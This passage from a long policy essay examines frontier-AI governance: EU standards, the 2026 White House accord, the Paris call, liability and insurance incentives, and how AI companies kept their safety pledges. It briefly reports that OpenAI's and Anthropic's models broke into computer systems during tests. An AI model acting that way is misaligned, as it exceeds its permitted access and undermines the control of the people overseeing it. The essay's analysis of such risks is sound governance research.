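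The standards are also late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, partly because companies would have had no standards to follow. Private committees therefore influenced when a public law took effect, though there is no evidence that they stalled on purpose.

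### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU regulated general-purpose models before these standards were ready. The Commission's AI Office asked independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The experts published it in July 2025, about two months after the deadline. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security.

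A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that refuses has to convince the Commission in some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta could ignore the Hiroshima code without consequences, but it must obey the AI Act whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

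The safety chapter focuses on the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. It usually requires outside evaluators as well. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but it must explain its criteria to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

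- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

Involving the board is useful because a safety team that has lost an argument with managers may have no one else to appeal to. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The four commitments also don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings, send them to the government or delay a release after a bad report. The wording, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), allows an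 "auditor or evaluator", so a company could perhaps satisfy it with a narrow study of one model.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her company sells accredited AI audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Several powerful companies did not join the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

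In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the accord is closer to collaboration than to orchestration, because the government deals with the companies directly. That could change if an independent body took over writing standards. For now, the signatories have agreed to meet regularly and write the standards themselves, though the industry's planned standards authority might take over.

On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By then they will also announce a process for introducing internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance. After two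 months, the main joint result was a timetable, though individual companies had done more on their own. Anthropic, for example, had given METR access to its internal systems.

### The Paris call

On 9 November, France brought together a wider group of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Official copies of the call list different signatories. The table compares the copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with the copy in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

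| | Canadian copy, 9 November | Dutch copy, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

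The call remained open to new signatures, so the Dutch list may be newer. But the three extra governments had all attended the meeting, and the Dutch ministry may have counted them for that reason. The reason for Sakana AI's disappearance is unclear. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that seven companies sent executives to the meeting, which is probably why some press reports give seven companies. The wording also differs slightly. The copies from the Netherlands and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

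The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore the only developers that signed both the call and the White House Accord.

Some promises in the Paris call are more specific than those in the accord. Developers promise to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters because the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests, not after a sale. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and in a public repository, which would make companies easier to compare than the OECD's reports do. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale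 damage, including across borders.

Other passages allow signatories to do little. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can argue that it already does enough. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this means little in countries where the authorities have not set or recognised any.

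*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories have no common limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. According to Libnanews (2026), the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Britain wants to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, Libnanews adds, so the Paris call may do more to set the agenda for later talks than to change what companies do now.

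### Can a public promise bind a company?

The arrangements differ most in what a government can do when a company breaks its word.

| Arrangement | Orchestrator | Intermediary | Target | Main tools | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | The G7 | The OECD | Developers of advanced AI | Agenda-setting, endorsement | Embarrassment |
| European standards | The European Commission | CEN and CENELEC, with some work by ISO and the IEC | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Formal requests, money, expertise | Fines for breaking the AI Act |
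| Code of Practice | The European Commission | The independent experts who led the drafting | Developers of general-purpose models | Convening, easier proof of compliance | Fines for breaking the AI Act |
| White House Accord | The Trump administration | None yet, though auditors could become one | The six signatories | Convening, endorsement | None in the accord, but possibly consumer law |
| Paris call | The French government | None with a firm task, though a network of government AI institutes may help | The companies that signed | Convening, agenda-setting | None in the declaration |

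The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company made a statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Specific promises are the easiest to enforce. The FTC would have a strong case against a company that falsely tells customers it has hired an external auditor. It would struggle to prove that a company's controls are not "robust", and a company that says it "will aim" to hold a board meeting has promised only to try.

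The FTC has used this power against companies that broke voluntary codes. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over claims that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC also alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code. In 2014 the FTC acted against a certifier, TRUSTe, which had told the public that it rechecked the privacy practices of certified companies every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks, and the company paid $200,000. An AI auditor that claimed to have done tests it had skipped could face a similar case.

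A company often faces little penalty for a first offence, because the FTC usually obtains an order that forbids further deception, and heavy penalties follow only if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid no fine when it settled charges of breaking its privacy promises in 2011, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. A company can also openly withdraw a promise before it stops keeping it, because deception law prohibits false statements but doesn't stop a company from changing its mind.

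Enforcement also depends on the FTC's willingness to sue. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, according to Crowell & Moring. So he will know what the companies have agreed to, but he may hesitate to expose the failure of an agreement the president signed. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

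A legislature can remove much of this uncertainty by making companies follow what they publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Illinois audit law imposes a similar duty. Both laws hold developers only to commitments they chose themselves.

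### Do voluntary schemes delay laws or prepare them?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the White House Accord. It argues that voluntary commitments can adapt as AI changes, while the FTC can punish companies that break them. It also expects audits to find faults before they cause harm, and to help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. It approves of letting companies choose auditors without a government licence. The Gujarat experiment, which took the choice of auditor away from the plants, is a reason to doubt that companies should have it.

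Cato also sees gaps. A new developer that never signed would have no obligations, and smaller companies had no say in rules that courts might later treat as the industry standard. The government's powers are also undefined, and Cato worries that officials could punish companies with little justification, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

The main argument against the accord is that it gives politicians an excuse not to legislate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accept only that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law over time. Crowell & Moring observe that the White House chose this light approach while calls for regulation were growing.

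Experiments in environmental policy support this worry. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The White House Accord covers most of the leading American developers, so it could have a similar effect. However, the experiments measured attitudes, not whether laws failed to pass.

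European car emissions show how a voluntary scheme can both delay a law and help legislators make one later. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, from about 186 in 1995, and the EU held off setting a binding limit. In 2008 the average was still about 154 grams, and the following year the EU passed a law that required 130 by 2015. Carmakers beat that target in laboratory tests, although emissions on the road fell by less. The voluntary agreement had delayed the law by roughly a decade, but it also gave legislators a way to measure progress and clear evidence that carmakers had missed their target.

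The EU's 2018 code on disinformation led to law more directly. Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023. In 2025 the EU incorporated the code into the Digital Services Act's framework, so large platforms that sign it now face yearly compliance audits. Signing is still optional, but the Act requires large platforms to deal with serious risks whether or not they sign.

Threats of punishment may not make companies sincere, though. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American companies that had promised the environmental regulator to police themselves. Companies were more likely to keep this promise when regulators inspected their industry heavily, but less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. A government that wants voluntary promises to work therefore needs to keep inspecting companies after they make them.

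Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's elements, including independent evaluation, and Amodei asked for mandatory rules two months after he signed the accord. The accord could help such a bill if its January deadlines give legislators something to measure, as the carmakers' target did by setting a number that anyone could compare with the results. But the six AI companies have promised to install controls, and each can decide what counts as a working control.

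## Testing the incentives against catastrophic harm to outsiders

If governments let AI companies decide what counts as a working control, the pressure to choose strict controls has to come from elsewhere. In most private schemes it comes from buyers who insist on a certificate. There are five reasons to doubt that certification paid for by buyers can protect outsiders from an AI catastrophe:

1. Buyers pay mainly for their own safety.
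2. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.
3. Disasters are so rare that a certifier's record doesn't show whether its work is any good.
4. A single developer outside the scheme can cause the disaster.
5. A member that holds back a product loses business to its rivals.

If all five hold, developers will spend much less on outsiders' safety than it is worth. This argument covers only financial incentives. Some managers care about outsiders anyway, as Anthropic's did when they refused the Pentagon's terms, but a certification scheme can't choose who runs its member companies.

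### An example with numbers

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage, almost all of it to outsiders. Its developer could pay at most $200 billion. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss without the safeguard | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Yearly benefit of the safeguard | $1 billion | $100 million |
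| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result | $700 million gain | $200 million loss |

Certification would therefore have to bring the developer at least $200 million a year in extra profit. If the developer keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $800 million in extra sales, or 2% of revenue if it sells $40 billion a year. That is plausible if large customers insist on a certificate that requires the safeguard. But if they also accept a certificate that doesn't require it, the developer can win the same sales and save $300 million.

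The result changes with the assumptions.

| What changes | Yearly benefit to the developer | Would it install the safeguard without certification? |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard costs only $80 million | $100 million | Yes |
| The yearly chance of disaster is 0.3% | $300 million | It breaks even |
| The developer can pay $600 billion | $300 million | It breaks even |
| Victims have only a 50% chance of winning in court | $50 million | No, it would lose $250 million |
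| Managers believe the yearly chance is 0.01% | $10 million, in their view | No, they would expect to lose $290 million |
| Shareholders would lose $1 trillion in a disaster | $500 million | Yes |

Smaller disasters also create no conflict. If the damage were $200 billion, the developer would have to pay for all of it, and the safeguard would cost more than it was worth to anyone.

The case in which shareholders lose $1 trillion is a serious problem for the argument. A company's share price depends on the future profits investors expect. If the company collapses, victims can't collect those profits, but the shareholders still lose them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses a model of this effect by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. In their model, companies are more careful when the main threat to their survival is lawsuits rather than poor profits.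 Trout thinks many AI start-ups worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare disaster. He adds that the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the danger.

### Do the same reasons apply to timber and food?

| Reason for doubt | Forestry | Food safety | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay mainly for their own safety | Yes, unless campaigners intervene | Yes, but most victims are buyers | Yes |
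| A company can't lose more than it owns | Rarely matters | Matters for small producers | Matters for the largest disasters |
| Certifiers have no useful track record | No | No | Yes |
| One non-member can cause the whole disaster | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Rivals gain when a member holds back | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Buyers' own safety.** Competition already gives developers a reason to prevent accidents that hurt customers. For example, Trout expects a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts to gain a large advantage. Food certification benefits from the same motive, because contaminated melons harm the supermarket's own customers. Buyers sometimes act to protect outsiders too. Timber buyers lose nothing when a distant forest disappears, yet Home Depot helped protect Chilean forests after campaigners threatened its reputation. But those campaigners could point to forests that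 companies had already cleared, and it is harder to shame a bank for using a model that might one day help cause an epidemic.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. In 2011, shortly after an auditor rated Jensen Farms in Colorado "superior", listeria on its melons killed 33 people. The farm went bankrupt the following year. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's study of Texas. After the state began requiring oil and gas producers to guarantee that they could pay for environmental damage, about 6% of them left the market, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply.

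Trout is less worried about large AI developers. He calculates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay for $20 billion of damage, although some start-ups could not. He concludes that the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than limited liability does. But he chose $20 billion because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Almost no company could pay for $2 trillion of damage.

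Buyers can learn almost nothing from a certifier's clean track record if it has few clients and disasters are rare. Suppose a certifier has five clients, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster. It has a 90% chance of getting through 20 years without one if its work achieves nothing, and a 95% chance if its work halves the risk. A food certifier with 1,000 farms might see ten outbreaks a year if its work is useless and five if it halves the risk, a difference buyers could notice within a few years. In forestry, satellite images show every year how much forest an owner has cleared.

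**Non-members.** A scheme can be useful even if one developer stays out. If five developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and the four that join halve theirs, the total risk falls from about 0.5% to 0.3%. But the developer that stays out may be the most reckless. If its own chance is 1%, the total falls only from about 1.4% to 1.2%. Even well-intentioned developers can misjudge the risk. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse", and Trout applies the term to AI.

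Careful loggers and farmers also lose sales to cheaper competitors, but many AI developers believe that whoever gets ahead now may stay ahead for good. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, but that is weak evidence of what companies spend on it. Law professor Gabriel Weil notes in a LawAI blog post that a developer can push its rivals to move faster and take less care, yet courts can't sensibly hold it responsible for the harm those rivals then cause.

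### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

A law could require developers to insure against catastrophes. If the insurer prices the risk properly, a developer that installs the safeguard pays a lower premium every year. But the amount of cover limits the saving. In the example, with $20 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $200 billion, the safeguard would reduce the premium by about $10 million a year, and the developer would still be $190 million short.

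The nuclear industry faced a similar difficulty in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited American operators' liability for accidents and guaranteed some money for victims. Each operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If damages exceeded that total, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more. Of the industries it examines, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI.

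Europe's Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). These sums are small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen (about $190 billion), roughly twelve times the American pool.

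A pool could still give developers a reason to watch each other. If four rivals each had to pay $100 billion towards the disaster in the example, the safeguard would together save them $200 million a year, exactly the amount missing from the developer's own incentive. But each would owe more than six times the entire American nuclear pool. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging. Trout points out that nuclear operators have shared the cost of large accidents since 1975, but did not begin to police each other effectively until after Three Mile Island. He suspects that a bill payable only after an accident is too easy to ignore.

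Trout therefore prefers premiums that developers pay in advance. He recommends a law that requires the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A mutual could pay for safety research that benefits all its members, and the members could use their votes to pressure a careless one. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it set up just to cover itself. He warns that a law requiring only about $100 million of cover for a wide range of minor risks would do much less good.

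Some evidence supports this focus on catastrophes. According to Trout, insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes companies less careful, while insurance for large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce harm. Insurers price some rare dangers, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, but the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the long closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund his research.

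His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposed making developers alone liable for certain catastrophes, up to a limit, even if they were not careless. Victims would avoid long arguments about fault, but the limit would again leave developers with no financial reason to prevent damage above it.

### Punishing near misses

Weil proposes a different solution, punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. His Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that the developer can afford to pay for, so that it would pay for the larger risk before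 a catastrophe happened.

In the example, the developer would leave $1.8 trillion of damage unpaid, an average of $1.8 billion a year. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident. If a court added $180 billion in punitive damages to each such accident, the developer would on average pay the missing $1.8 billion a year. A safeguard that halved both risks would then be worth about $1 billion a year to the developer, so it would install the safeguard even without a certificate.

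Three things could go wrong:

- **There may be no smaller accidents.** Weil acknowledges in the LawAI post that his method struggles with risks that give no warning. If the smaller accident had only a 0.1% yearly chance, the court would have to add $1.8 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay.
- **The developer might prevent only the smaller accidents.** Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the catastrophic risk.
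- **Courts might refuse.** In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the example, they are 180 times the compensation.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, defends this approach against three scholars who think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The example supports the three scholars on risks that give no warning, because a regulator can require a safeguard before anyone is hurt.

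### What insurers will cover now

Insurers currently offer far less cover than either proposal needs. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.0025% of the damage in the example. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) offer limits of $25 million or more per organisation. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

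Anthropic has likewise warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company's insurance also did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

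Insurers especially fear many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $5 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $50 million. But if all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere, the insurer owes $5 billion. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but fears a failure that affects thousands.

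Many insurers have therefore prepared to leave AI out of ordinary business policies (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. In November *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas 2026) warned insurance brokers that most of their clients had not checked their policies.

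An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, said it had no immediate plans to do so. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is still "silent", meaning that policies neither mention nor exclude it. Neither silence nor exclusion does much for outsiders, because insurers don't ask customers to reduce risks they haven't noticed and no longer need to once they have excluded them. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to help build a market for AI insurance, but mainly to speed up the use of AI.

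AIUC tries to connect insurance with safety. It writes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives AIUC a better incentive than most certifiers have, but only for losses that the policy covers. If an insurer had sold the developer in the example a $50 million policy, the safeguard would save the insurer an average of just $25,000 a year.

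ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to use an AIUC-1 policy. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 simulated attacks and mentions giving a customer wrong information as an example of what businesses can insure against. Such testing could make voice agents more reliable, but it would not show whether a frontier model can help design a virus.

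Insurance might influence executives more directly. David Sacks has suggested that if a company reports a safety problem internally under the White House Accord, its insurer could sometimes use the report to deny cover for executives' personal liability. That would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage employees from reporting it.

### Can large buyers demand protection for outsiders?

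Private buyers have little reason to pay for the safeguard. Suppose 1,000 large customers could close the developer's $200 million gap by paying $200,000 more each. Any one of them could refuse, save $200,000 and leave the outcome almost unchanged. If most of them reasoned this way, the developer would not install the safeguard.

A government has a better reason to pay because its own citizens are among the outsiders. At the 25% profit margin assumed earlier, governments would need to make $800 million of yearly purchases depend on the safeguard. One contract would rarely be enough, but several large governments could reach that total together. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, a label for machines that use less power when idle. The federal government was the world's largest computer buyer, and most manufacturers soon complied. However,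 Energy Star was cheap to meet and cut buyers' electricity bills, whereas the safeguard costs $300 million and protects against a disaster that will probably never happen.

The contract would also have to cover every version of the model, including those the developer uses internally. Otherwise the developer could sell a safe version to the government and a dangerous one to everyone else. Governments don't always want more protection, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. A developer that sells only abroad has no government contract to lose.

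### When one developer's disaster threatens the others

Developers may have a reason to protect outsiders even if no buyer asks them to, because a disaster at one company could bring ruinous regulation on all of them. The same fear led American nuclear operators to create INPO. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for years, and opposition to nuclear power grew as far away as Germany and Switzerland.

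AIUC, in a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage. Wider losses could reach trillions if insurers, customers and investors pulled back, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The report's basic point is reasonable, since frightened customers might avoid every developer's models, though some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as marketing for AI insurance.

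Suppose there are five developers like the one in the example, each worth $400 billion. A disaster at any of them would lead to regulation that cuts the value of each of the other four by 30%, or $120 billion. The table shows the yearly result for one developer.

| Who installs the safeguard | Benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | Zero |
| Only this developer | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million loss |
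| All five | $340 million | $300 million | $40 million gain |
| Only the other four | $240 million | None | $240 million gain |

All five do better if everyone installs the safeguard, so they have reason to agree on a common rule. But each would save another $200 million a year by breaking the rule while the others kept it, so they would need inspections and penalties that cost a violator more than that saving. If regulation would cut their value by less than 25%, even a rule that everyone obeyed would cost them more than it saved.

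Common fate gives developers the strongest reason to police each other under these conditions:

- The public and the government would blame the whole industry, including careful companies.
- Rivals would lose more from the backlash than they would gain by taking over the offender's customers.
- The developers are few enough to watch each other and can punish one that cheats.
- They take the danger seriously before it happens and expect to be in business long enough to suffer the consequences.

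These conditions often fail. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded that model, but airlines could still fly Airbus planes. A government might also protect the AI industry after a disaster because it considers AI vital to the economy or national security. The White House responded to the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with a voluntary accord, which gave developers little reason to expect ruinous federal regulation, although the break-ins caused far less harm than a catastrophe would. A developer that expects to win the race within a few years may not care about regulation after that. A foreign developer that doesn't sell in the United States would have little to fear from American voters.

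Even when companies share a common fate, they may protect their reputation by hiding problems. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. AI developers could likewise press a rival to keep quiet about a near miss, unless the law requires the rival to tell a regulator.

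## Testing the record: how frontier AI companies kept their safety commitments

These incentives suggest that a developer will keep a safety promise until it becomes burdensome, then try to get out of it. Developers have made enough public promises since 2023 to test this, although much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models for dangers and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

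The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, for example whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

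The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. These six were also among the first to sign, so the gap doesn't show that membership makes a company more careful.

| Promise | Result | How to read it |
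|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | 17% on average, and 11 companies scored zero | Companies have some reason to keep security details secret, and some of them hardly develop models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average, and eight companies scored zero | Secrecy is a poor excuse, since a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports |
| Share non-public information with the government | Two of 16 companies | Others may have done so in confidence |
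| Help citizens understand AI | None of 16 companies | The promise is vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count |
| Label AI-made images and sound | 92% on average | Half the companies make no such models and got the points automatically |

A low score can mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without publicly documenting it. A company that kept 27 of the 30 promises but documented only 16 would score 53%, the same as a company that kept only those 16. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

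The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies describe what their models can do, for example, but they would do that anyway to attract customers. None of the 30 questions was about whether a company had delayed a profitable model, so the scores provide little evidence about promises that are expensive to keep. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as success and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

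### The AI Safety Index and the Seoul promises

The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026) does cover promises that are expensive to keep. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index's two-page summary shows no grade above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.

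The institute supplements public documents with a survey of the companies. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time in the previous edition. Still, the grades depend heavily on judgement. The experts choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. The institute also has its own position on AI development, and called for a pause in 2023. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

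The most important finding, which doesn't depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments replaced it with anything durable. The institute also found that the same four companies had gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

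These retreats bear on the promises developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

Most of the leading developers kept the first promise. Williams and Freund count 11 companies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. But the institute found in mid-2026 that the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, had still not published a framework. It also told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. The four leading companies have weakened the second promise, which could force a developer to give up an entire product.

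### How Anthropic changed its pause pledge

Anthropic has explained its retreat in more detail than the other companies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with biological weapons.

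The pledge always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

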